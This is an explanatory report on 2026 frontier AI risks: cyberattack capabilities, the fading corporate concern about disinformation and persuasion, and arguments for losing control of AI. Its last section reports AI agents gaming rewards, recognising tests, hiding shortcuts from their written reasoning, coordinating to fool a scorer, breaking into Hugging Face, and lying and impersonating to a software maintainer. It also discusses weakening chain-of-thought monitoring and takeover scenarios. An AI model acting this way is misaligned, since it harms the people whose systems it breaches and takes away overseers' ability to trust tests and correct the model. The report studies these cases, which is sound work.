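A company that warns its model can break into well-protected networks is also telling customers that the model is very capable. Axios pointed out in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to sell shares to the public, and wanted to impress Wall Street while reassuring governments. In August, both had signed an open letter about AI-enabled attacks, along with Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) quotes the letter's claim that "we have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses". Some signatories sell AI and cloud services that organizations worried about such attacks might buy.

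Commercial motives, which the companies may well have had, can't explain the test results. AISI belongs to the British government and has no model to sell. It also published the failure of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not good publicity for OpenAI. OpenAI had some influence because AISI needed its cooperation to test an unreleased model without safeguards, but OpenAI couldn't make the attacks succeed.

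The advertising theory doesn't explain the cryptography statement well either, because the companies played down the immediate danger and the NSA, which has its own codebreakers, used stronger language than they did. OpenAI's decision to restrict Astra's strongest abilities is less convincing evidence of sincerity. It may have cost the company some sales, but exclusivity can also make a product more attractive.

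Advertising could more easily distort the companies' forecasts, because a claim that organizations have only months to prepare is hard to test at the time and encourages people to buy protection quickly.

### Do defenders gain as much?

A model that can find a flaw for an intruder can also find it for the software's owner, who can then fix it. The August letter's signatories wrote that AI is "already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Horne said in November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand in a month.

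The cryptographer Matthew Green was similarly hopeful about code-breaking in July 2026. He argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at it, because the world is already replacing its old methods and can test the new ones before relying on them (quoted in Willison, 2026). The exception would be if AI broke all the hard mathematical problems that cryptography depends on. The December findings fit this view so far, since the companies say the replacement standards are unaffected.

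Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks attackers will gain more from AI than defenders for now. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) sets out the argument. An attacker's AI gets a clear signal when it succeeds, because the exploit either works or doesn't, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. A defender's AI often gets no such signal, and it works on live systems, where a bad update can shut down the business it was supposed to protect. Chismon wrote that some board members see little difference between a botched defense and an attack. A person therefore has to approve each step, which is slow.

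This argument applies strongly to a hospital that has to install a repair on machines its doctors are using, and less to companies that write software, which can test a repair before they release it. So even if AI greatly increases the number of repairs available, many organizations may be no safer until they install them.

How long they have depends partly on models that anyone can download and run without a company's safeguards. In 2025 tests, these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at cyber tasks, though AISI later found a smaller gap. If the 2025 lag still held, models as capable as Mythos would become freely available between October 2026 and February 2027. However, AISI warned that its findings don't predict whether downloadable models will match the recent jumps.

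### Why this fear is easier to check

A successful cyberattack is easy to recognize, which helps an attacker's AI but also makes warnings about such attacks easier to check. A tester can see whether a model took over the administrator account without judging the model's intentions. Disinformation is harder to assess because its harm depends on what people come to believe, and fears about loss of control are partly about systems that nobody has built yet.

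Some claims about code-breaking are just as easy to check. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its researchers had used Mythos to find an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), Green explains that anyone can run the attack on a weakened version of HAWK and see within hours whether it recovers the secret keys. Anthropic also reported a new attack on a simplified form of AES, a widely used cipher. This attack is harder to verify, because even when a computer checks the proof, an expert has to confirm that it proves the right thing. Neither result affected systems in use.

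The December findings are much harder for the public to check because the companies are keeping their methods secret. Anthropic and OpenAI noted in their statement that the US government called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography after the companies told it about the findings, which suggests officials took them seriously.

Tests of what a model can do don't measure how much harm real attacks would cause. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to, which at least shows that these skills work outside a simulation. Criminal use took longer to appear. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks within months. By late September software makers had released a record number of fixes, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks.

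On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. One AI tool was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers typically combined such tools with cheap downloadable models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

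So far these attacks fit Horne's prediction that attackers would exploit old weaknesses faster better than they resemble the original research AISI saw on Zero Energy. None of the weaknesses was new, and the NCSC said ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. The tools were easy to detect, though the agency warned that later ones might not be. If criminals start using AI to exploit flaws nobody knew about, that will be much stronger evidence that they have the abilities AISI saw in its tests.

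## What became of the worry about disinformation?

In 2019 OpenAI held back a language model because its staff feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news. By the end of 2025 the company had stopped treating persuasion as a danger that could hold up a release, and had launched an app for making realistic fake videos. Researchers in general still rank false information among their top concerns. At the companies, the remaining worry has shifted from strangers flooding the internet with lies toward what a chatbot could talk its own users into.

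Disinformation, misinformation and persuasion are different problems, and evidence about one often has little bearing on the others. Disinformation is false content that someone spreads to deceive people. Misinformation is false but not meant to deceive, as when a chatbot mistakenly gives a voter the wrong polling date. Persuasion means changing what people think or do, and it can rely entirely on facts.

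### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in the text of 8 million web pages, and the model could continue almost any opening with several plausible paragraphs. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the model, listed four kinds of misuse: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam or phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords). Its authors included Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic.

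OpenAI's researchers mainly feared that a model that wrote posts would make disinformation campaigns cheaper for political groups, which already used fake accounts and teams of trolls. So OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version of its model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It called this an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

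GPT-2 was a poor tool for writing propaganda by later standards. It produced reasonable text about half the time on topics that were common in its training data, such as Brexit, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, with a version about a quarter of the full size in May and one about half the size in August. Its August report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), found "minimal evidence of misuse so far". But according to the summary in *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI's research partners confirmed that the model's output could be as credible as New York Times articles and was very hard to detect. Five other groups had replicated the full model. In November OpenAI released the full version, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse", as The Verge (2019) reported.

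Critics had objected from the start. The digital-rights group EFF thought OpenAI could have handled the release much better, whether or not it was right to withhold the model, and warned against hinting at dangers without backing them up. KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), by a former OpenAI intern, discussed accusations that the company wanted hype, though its author was "pretty shocked" by how well the model wrote. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

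The lack of apparent misuse over those nine months didn't prove the fear wrong, because OpenAI kept the full model from the public for nearly all of that time and good fakes are hard to notice. But withholding the model can't have protected anyone for long if five groups could copy it within six months. OpenAI had expected copies and said it mainly wanted to give the field more time to discuss the implications.

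### Persuasion in the companies' risk frameworks

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, AI that acts autonomously, and persuasion. OpenAI graded each on a scale from "low" to "critical". It removed the persuasion category in April 2025, by which time its recent models had reached "medium" on it, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

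OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". To qualify, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The passage on persuasion refers to this definition, and even a propaganda campaign that swung an election would be unlikely to meet it.

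OpenAI measures its major new models against each danger it tracks, and it can't release a model that reaches "High" until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. These rules no longer cover persuasion, which OpenAI now addresses in other ways. It bans the use of its products to manipulate political views, campaign or lobby. It supports technical standards and state laws meant to show where AI content came from. It also investigates influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway opinion, but it can detect only those that use its own products. A list of banned accounts also doesn't show how many people believed the posts.

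Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators. OpenAI had similarly written that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was not even on the framework's second list, "Research Categories". OpenAI uses that list for dangers that need more study, such as help with nuclear weapons and models that hide their abilities during tests.

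Five months later, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added "harmful manipulation" to the misuse risks in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), alongside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. A model reaches the critical level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Before releasing such a model to the public, the company would have to review a written argument that its safeguards are adequate.

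Google DeepMind labeled the new level for manipulation "exploratory" and warned that it might change substantially. It recommended the same protection against model theft as for its cyber and weapons entries, but less than for AI that speeds up AI research. It reasoned that harm from manipulation would come more slowly and that society could defend itself. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April 2026 revision, still lists manipulation as a misuse risk.

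OpenAI and Google DeepMind may disagree less about the danger of disinformation than about which risks belong on the list. OpenAI's last criterion excludes slow harm that society can repair. Google DeepMind also expected the harm from disinformation to be slow, but included it anyway.

### What staff said about Sora and advertising

On September 30, 2025, OpenAI launched Sora, a social app for ten-second AI videos in which users can put themselves and anyone who gives permission. John Hallman, who works on pre-training (the first stage of building a model), wrote that he "felt some concern" when he learned of the release, but that the team had done the best it could. Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, felt a "mix of worry and excitement". He thought it was too early for OpenAI to congratulate itself on avoiding the pitfalls of social media and deepfakes (realistic fake images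 or recordings of people).

These were mild criticisms from people who still worked there and may have held back. In its launch post, OpenAI described other problems as "top of mind": doomscrolling, addiction, isolation and feeds that train users to keep watching. It presented the app's design as a response to them.

To guard against deception, OpenAI blocked videos of public figures who hadn't agreed to appear and put a moving watermark on downloaded clips. Within days, the journalist Hayden Field (2025) reported in *I've fallen into Sora's slippery slop* that the watermark was small, some paying users could get videos without it, and unmarked clips were already circulating on X.

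Releasing Sora was less of a reversal of the GPT-2 decision than it looks, because OpenAI kept control of the model. In 2019 OpenAI was deciding whether to publish GPT-2 itself, which it could never have taken back. It runs Sora on its own computers, so it can refuse requests or close the app, though it can't recall a convincing video that someone has already copied to another site.

Sam Altman openly gave revenue as one reason for launching the Sora app. In a post quoted in Platformer's *What everyone is saying about Sora*, he wrote that OpenAI needed capital to build AI that can do science, and that he hoped to "make some money given all that compute need".

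The next public dispute was also about money. Zoë Hitzig, who had spent two years at OpenAI helping shape how it built and priced its models, resigned in February 2026 as the company began testing ads in ChatGPT. In a New York Times essay, which DT Next reprinted, she wrote that users had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had "no ulterior agenda". She warned that ads based on those conversations could manipulate people in ways that nobody yet has the tools to understand.

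Hitzig didn't oppose all advertising, and she expected OpenAI's first ads to follow its rules, which required ads to be clearly labeled, placed below the answer, and kept from influencing it. She worried that later ads wouldn't, because a company that depends on ad revenue has strong reasons to override such rules. She argued that Facebook had dropped its early privacy promises in this way. She suggested that business customers could subsidize free access, or that an independent board could have binding power over the use of personal data.

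Altman defended ads as a way to offer better AI to people who can't afford a subscription, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). He was replying to Anthropic, which had run Super Bowl commercials promising to keep ads out of Claude. Anthropic had an obvious interest in arguing against ads. Hitzig had less to gain, and pricing was part of her job, so her view of the incentives deserves some weight. But she was making a forecast and gave no example of an ad that had manipulated anyone.

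Hitzig worried about OpenAI itself, whereas OpenAI's concern when it announced GPT-2 in 2019 was that outsiders might misuse the model.

### How much can a chatbot change minds?

A company could use its chatbot for politics as well as advertising. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball. People noticed quickly, but a subtler campaign might escape attention. To test that possibility, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

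The researchers recruited registered voters in three US states and gave them four weeks to get used to the service, then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue, whenever the subject fitted naturally, against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone). The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, people in one of those two groups also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

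Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, studied behavior as well as opinions. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models spent about seven minutes trying to persuade people to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. To sign, they had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive updates. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

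| Experiment | What the AI did | Change in the direction it argued |
|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues | Argued in secret for eight weeks | 1 percentage point in support for a $1,500 monthly income |
| Velez and colleagues | Argued openly, once | 21 points in support for the same policy |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, first experiment | Asked people to sign a petition | 12.8 points more signed |
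| Hackenburg and colleagues, second experiment | Asked again, with new strategies | 19.7 points more signed |

The secret campaign had few chances to work. After five weeks, only a third of its targets had been in a conversation that mentioned basic income. The team then added economic news and topic suggestions to the service, and the share rose to 60%.

That shortage of openings explains only part of the difference. On a broader scale of attitudes to basic income, the secret campaign moved people by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's answers vary), compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. If the campaign affected only the 60% who saw the subject come up, it moved them by about 0.057 on average, still only about a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. Passing remarks are evidently much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

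A shift of one point could still decide a close election if a company tried this on all its users. But the margin of error runs from 1.6 points in the opposite direction to 3.7 points in the intended one, so the true effect on votes might be zero. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company could have much influence only by persuading people openly, which would be easier to regulate and more likely to annoy customers.

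This is reassuring about secret political campaigns, but less so about advertising, because people often ask chatbots what to buy and basic income rarely comes up in ordinary conversation. Someone who asks a chatbot how to vote also gives it a chance to influence them that the secret campaign lacked.

In the petition experiments, the models and strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign. The AI's effect on signing was mostly on people who already supported the cause. So a campaign might achieve a lot by getting sympathizers to act, and a study that measured only opinions would miss this. However, signing a petition takes little effort, and Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to take part. They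 doubt that many people would sit through such conversations without being paid.

Google DeepMind has tested manipulation more directly. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) defines manipulation as exploiting emotional and cognitive weaknesses to trick people into harmful choices, as distinct from persuading them with facts and evidence. The company ran nine studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. In some of the studies, it told the AI to manipulate people about investments or dietary supplements. The AI was least effective on health, and success on one subject didn't predict success on another, so the results of an experiment on basic income may not hold for other subjects.

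None of these experiments tested fake news articles or videos, so they don't show whether the fear that OpenAI's staff had in 2019 was justified. There is less evidence on fabricated video. The researcher Messing told NPR (2025) that experts had "collectively panicked about deepfakes" a few years earlier, yet few of those videos had caught on and society hadn't decayed. But Messing was also "speechless" at the quality of Sora's videos, and thought the app might begin an era in which people no longer believe what they see online. Sora came out almost a year after the 2024 US presidential election, so a finding that deepfakes did little harm in that election is weak evidence about the effects of tools this good.

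### Why did the companies' attention move?

The weak effects of AI persuasion can't fully explain why OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025. The strongest evidence that secret persuasion does little appeared 19 months later, in November 2026, and OpenAI's own ratings for persuasion had been rising when it made the decision. OpenAI argued only that harm from persuasion fell outside its criteria, not that AI is bad at persuading people. The lack of visible damage from GPT-2 and early deepfakes may have made the choice easier.

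Avoiding political backlash is a plausible motive, but there is little direct evidence for it. A company that polices persuasion has to decide which political messages are manipulative, and any decision will anger somebody. Yet OpenAI kept its bans on political manipulation and campaigning, which carry the same risk.

The case for commercial interest is stronger. People may prefer a chatbot that is charming and convincing, and a "High" rating for persuasion would have forced OpenAI to add safeguards to its main product. Altman's comments on Sora show that revenue influenced at least one decision about a product that could obviously be used to deceive. But the ad tests began ten months after the framework changed, and no public evidence connects the two. Google makes most of its money from advertising, yet it added manipulation to its framework, though that entry is provisional and may require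 little of the company.

The documents best support the explanation that graver fears displaced the worry about disinformation. The revision that removed persuasion from OpenAI's tracked dangers also made AI self-improvement a separate one, and OpenAI wrote that it had set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get proportionate attention. Amodei's public warnings have shifted similarly, from fake news in 2019 to engineered pathogens in 2026. The older worry persisted among some staff, and the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter from current and former employees still listed misinformation as a risk.

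This would also explain why researchers at large kept ranking false information so high. Surveys asked them what worried them, and false content is a harm they can already see. OpenAI's framework instead defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the main damage from AI-made falsehoods is that people stop trusting real evidence, it may never count as severe under that definition, however bad it gets.

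## Why do they think humans could lose control?

People at frontier AI companies who fear loss of control typically start from the fact that companies train models by rewarding high scores, which models sometimes learn to get in ways nobody intended. They think this is getting harder to catch because models can often tell when someone is testing them, and their written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they do. They also see AI speeding up the research that produces better AI. If that continues, they think models could improve faster than people can check them, until nobody can correct or stop them.

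Some of this has already happened, and some of it is prediction.

| Step in the argument | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models find unintended ways to get high scores | Observed, including in attacks on real companies |
| Models recognize tests and adjust their behavior | Observed, but how much this distorts the results is uncertain |
| Written reasoning becomes a less reliable guide | Observed in a Google training run, and OpenAI reports a decline in its own tests |
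| AI speeds up AI research | Observed for coding and well-defined tasks, forecast for research as a whole |
| Models improve faster than people can oversee them | Forecast |
| Humans permanently lose control | Forecast |

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, makes the argument more fully than is usual for someone inside a lab. His job is to make models more capable, not to look for their dangers.

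Two other people connected with OpenAI make related arguments. Paul Christiano once led alignment research there and helped invent the method of training models on human ratings of their answers. He recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, but says he speaks as a private citizen. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who is now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, worries about a more gradual loss of control.

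### Training rewards the score

Engineers create a model by setting up a huge network of numbers and repeating a simple step that nudges the numbers toward better results, rather than by writing its behavior line by line. Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed". Researchers can study small mechanisms inside the network, much as neuroscientists study a brain, but they can't fully predict what the model will do in a new situation.

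Suppose a company trains a coding model on 1,000 tasks, and 50 of them are impossible because of a mistake, but a trick can still pass the automatic checks. A model that never cheats can pass at most 950 tasks, while one that cheats when it gets stuck can pass all 1,000, so training rewards cheating. If the company adds a check that catches half of the tricks, the model still gains from the 25 tricks that get through, and training now favors tricks that the new check misses.

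Pachocki distinguishes "goal alignment", which means that a model tries to do what someone asked, from "value alignment", which means that it follows broad principles, such as honesty, even when its instructions are unclear or the situation is unfamiliar. He considers value alignment more important in the long run, and thinks the main difficulty is generalization, meaning whether a model applies what it learned in training to situations that training never covered.

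Pachocki describes two methods companies use to try to teach a model good values, each with a weakness. In one, another AI grades the model's actions against a written set of principles. This works well on average, but it depends on which situations the training happened to include. The other method builds on good examples in the text the model first learned from. But if the company then trains the model hard on very difficult goals, the model can learn to bend its good-sounding principles until they permit whatever achieves the goal. Pachocki thinks this probably happened in recent security incidents involving another company's model.

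Christiano gave an example in a lecture in Toronto in November. Shivaune Field reports in *'Sock puppets'* (2026) that the UK's AI Security Institute gave a challenge to an agent based on Anthropic's Claude. To succeed, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent lied, used a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to support its request, and broke into the maintainer's email. Nobody had asked for any of this, but it all helped with the task.

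### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI invited three outside investigators to study it. Hjalmar Wijk and Cotra work for the nonprofit METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of another nonprofit, Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI reading messages and transcripts, and published their findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

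The trouble began with ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. In each task, an agent gets a faulty program and has to use one particular flaw to reach a hidden piece of text, called a flag. The instructions said an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way. But an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs can't be hacked using the intended flaw.

On July 8, OpenAI started experiments that ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. It had meant to keep them isolated from one another, but some agents with impossible tasks found a place to leave messages. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, and by July 13 they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

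Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, which should have been enough to cheat. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and it led them to think that an automated scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had got the flag without solving the task. So hundreds of them tried to fool this scorer. On July 10 one agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet. The next day about 700 agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face, hoping that records of other ExploitGym runs would show them how the scorer worked.

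Hundreds of agents attacked a company to learn how to get past a check they expected the scorer to run on their transcripts. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), OpenAI never ran that check.

Only a small fraction of the tens of thousands of agents were involved, but most of the others never used the message board. Of the 533 agents active on it during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they expected the research on cheating to be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

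The attack fits Pachocki's account of generalization well. He points out that the agents respected one limit by not trying to manipulate people into giving them access. Yet they ignored other limits that OpenAI had tried to teach them in different settings.

The conditions were unusual, however. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, which the investigators call a "highly-persistent internal model". The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model whose cyber safeguards OpenAI had switched off for the test. The investigation's agreed scope excluded how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI didn't pay the investigators, but it could remove non-public information from their report.

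Other incidents suggest that the attack wasn't isolated. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) lists a second company that OpenAI's agents breached, three companies that Claude models hacked during Anthropic's tests, and another escape at OpenAI in September, after which the company paused training. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026). These incidents show that the behavior occurs at more than one company, but not how often, because the lists don't include the number of times agents did similar work without trouble.

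### Tests that models recognize

A company could tolerate some bad behavior in its models if testing reliably caught it before release. But Christiano told his Toronto audience that "AI systems, when tested, can become aware that they are being tested" (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). He added that models already adjust their behavior to what they think the tester is looking for.

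A calculation with invented numbers shows how much less evidence tests provide when a model can recognize them. Suppose there is an even chance that a model is misaligned, and that an aligned model always passes. If a misaligned model can't recognize tests and misbehaves in half of them, it will pass ten in a row about once in a thousand tries, so a model that passes all ten is almost certainly aligned. Now suppose the misaligned model recognizes 95% of the tests and behaves well in those, but still misbehaves in half of the rest. It will pass all ten about 78% of the time, so ten clean results lower the chance that the model is misaligned only from 50% to 44%.

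An OpenAI researcher who has worked on AI for more than fifteen years considers this the most neglected part of the problem. The researcher's *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (September 2026) predicts that companies will build traps to test how models behave when they seem to have escaped control, and that the models will recognize the traps and behave well. Current models may already be the most capable ones whose good behavior can count as evidence.

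This reasoning makes the fear hard to refute, because misbehavior supports it and a model that behaves well may just be pretending. That would normally be a good reason to distrust an argument, but this one follows from something researchers have observed, and the researcher dismisses only good results from models that know they are being tested. Incidents in ordinary use offer another check, but nobody can safely stage the situation that matters most, in which a model really could escape human control.

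The agents that attacked Hugging Face were far less careful than this. They discussed cheating openly in their reasoning, even though they thought a scorer would read their transcripts. In the cases investigators saw, the agents were interested in altering their records only because of the automated scorer, never to deceive humans. So the models of July 2026 could still reveal their own cheating.

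### Written reasoning becomes a weaker guide

OpenAI has relied heavily on reading a model's chain of thought to catch bad behavior. This method depends on rewarding the model only for its results, not for how its reasoning looks, so that it has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in that reasoning. Pachocki writes that OpenAI has tried to train its models this way since its first reasoning model, o1-preview, and that it hid that model's reasoning from users partly to avoid pressure to make the reasoning look good.

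Google broke the rule by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run that penalized a model for taking shortcuts, but mistakenly applied the penalty to its written reasoning as well. The model learned, in part, to stop writing about its shortcuts. Shortcuts that it openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

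This is good evidence that punishing a model's reasoning makes the reasoning less honest, although it comes from a single training run. It doesn't show that reasoning becomes unreliable when a company follows the rule. Pachocki thinks this is happening too, and that OpenAI's ability to rely on the method is "progressively diminishing". He gives three reasons:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools. A company has to supervise many of those messages, so some of the pressure reaches the reasoning.
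- Models are getting better at thinking about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Models can do more without writing out any reasoning, which leaves nothing to read.

He bases the overall judgment on OpenAI's internal evaluations but gives no figures for them in the essay, so outsiders can't tell from it how fast the decline is. The admission is still awkward for OpenAI, which calls this method its primary bet.

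According to MINT Research, OpenAI found that software for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach in July. OpenAI wasn't running the software during those tests. This part of the failure was a decision that OpenAI could reverse, but the decline that Pachocki describes would make monitoring less informative even when a company used it.

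### AI speeds up AI research

In September 2026, OpenAI published figures on how much of its own research AI was doing. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the research staff were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. A typical researcher spent more than $600 a day running agents, and the top tenth spent more than $7,000. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.

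These figures don't mean that research was going three or four times as fast. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 measures effort, some of which may have achieved little. When agents succeeded at a job lasting four to eight hours, a person had usually stepped in at least once, and researchers rarely asked agents to do high-level planning. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under direction. It hopes that by March 2028 it will have an automated researcher that could set its own questions with less supervision.

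Based on internal results, Pachocki has a "strong expectation" that progress could continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement. He expects models over the next few years to make jumps at least as large as recent ones and to increasingly drive their own development.

The cycle is frightening because each round could be shorter than the last. Safety work that takes a year might be adequate if a new generation of models also takes a year, but not if a generation takes two months. In the same publication, OpenAI admitted that it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely with aligned models.

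Pachocki and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the rival lab Anthropic, also co-wrote a paper in September warning that AI could soon speed up its own development. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI was the lead author, and Geoffrey Hinton was another co-author.

Public rules may not affect the decisions that matter here. When he joined OpenAI in June, Ball argued that companies will increasingly make the most important choices before they release anything. Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* summarizes his view and includes among these choices self-improvement and internal deployment, meaning a company's own use of an unreleased model. A law that applies only when a company releases a model would come too late to affect them. Chan told reporters that models inside the labs often have had little safety testing and run without some of the safeguards on public versions.

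### From weak oversight to loss of control

A model that cheats on tests and improves quickly is dangerous, but it hasn't taken control of anything. The OpenAI researcher's *Personal Statement on AI Risk* uses two premises to explain why it might. The first is that training gives models goals that nobody intended, and models often go to extremes to achieve them. The second is that a model able to overpower humanity would have many new ways to achieve its goals. So if a model ever realizes that humans can't restrain it, nobody should be confident that it will stay within the limits humans intended.

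The researcher guesses that a model built to solve hard problems and run huge engineering projects might industrialize the planet until humans can't live on it. This argument doesn't require the model to hate people or to want power for its own sake. It is speculation, as the researcher more or less concedes by calling the exact outcome impossible to predict.

Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of an AI takeover within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He thought the risk would be significantly higher than 10% if companies didn't slow down. In that case, he also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at almost everything, within a year. If a takeover would require superintelligence, these estimates imply a chance of well over 30% that superintelligence arriving that quickly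 would lead to a takeover.

Paul Christiano expects the danger to come mainly from automated research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes his worry that automation will rapidly increase both the quality and the quantity of the labor in AI research. Humans would then have very little chance of competing with the resulting systems. Christiano also described in Toronto how such a system might resist a government that tried to shut it down. It could recruit human allies and exploit their quarrels, and people in the street might not know whether to blame the AI, the government or the companies.

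Christiano doubts that companies could simply stop when things start to look dangerous. If a lab paused with a very powerful model on its computers, a rival country might steal the model or the methods behind it and carry on. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports him saying that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their research on algorithms. He thinks labs should stop improving their training algorithms until they fix their security, which could take six to twelve months, though he admits that few people share this view.

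Ball describes how humans could lose control without an AI defeating them. He told an audience at Harvard in October that the industry has a "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force behind society and gradually take more control of companies and governing bodies. People in the industry don't think this is good, he said, but "share the intuition that it is inevitable". The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he urged his listeners to reject this consensus.

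He held a similar view on this before he joined OpenAI. He told podcast host Robert Wiblin that he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% to 90%, but that he worried more about humans gradually losing control than about rogue AI. Better tests and monitoring would do little to prevent a gradual loss of control, because every AI system might be doing exactly what its owner asked.

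### Do these agents want power, or just a good score?

The agents behind the Hugging Face attack were trying to pass a test, and investigators found no evidence that they were seeking power. Their activity on Hugging Face dropped sharply after they broke in and found nothing that would help them fool the scorer. An agent seeking access for its own sake would have had reason to keep it. The drop isn't conclusive, though, because many of the agents' runs, including those of the main coordinators, had also ended by then.

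A reader made a similar point in reply to one of the investigators, who had written in Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot, and possibly the last. The reader suggested that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator became useful ways to do that.

The usual reply is that this description is accurate but not reassuring. An agent that breaks into a company to pass a test has treated access to other people's computers as a useful step toward its goal, and greater power could be useful in the same way. It seems right that such a goal could push an agent to seek power, but this doesn't show how large the risk is. To get a score, the agents went only as far as one company's servers, for a few days. Nobody knows whether a similar motive would lead a much more capable model to disempower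 humanity.

The OpenAI researcher adds that the agents didn't act only to raise their own scores. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks but gave the other agents useful information. The researcher says this shows that training produces odd tendencies that just happened to correlate with reward, so fixing the rewards won't be enough.

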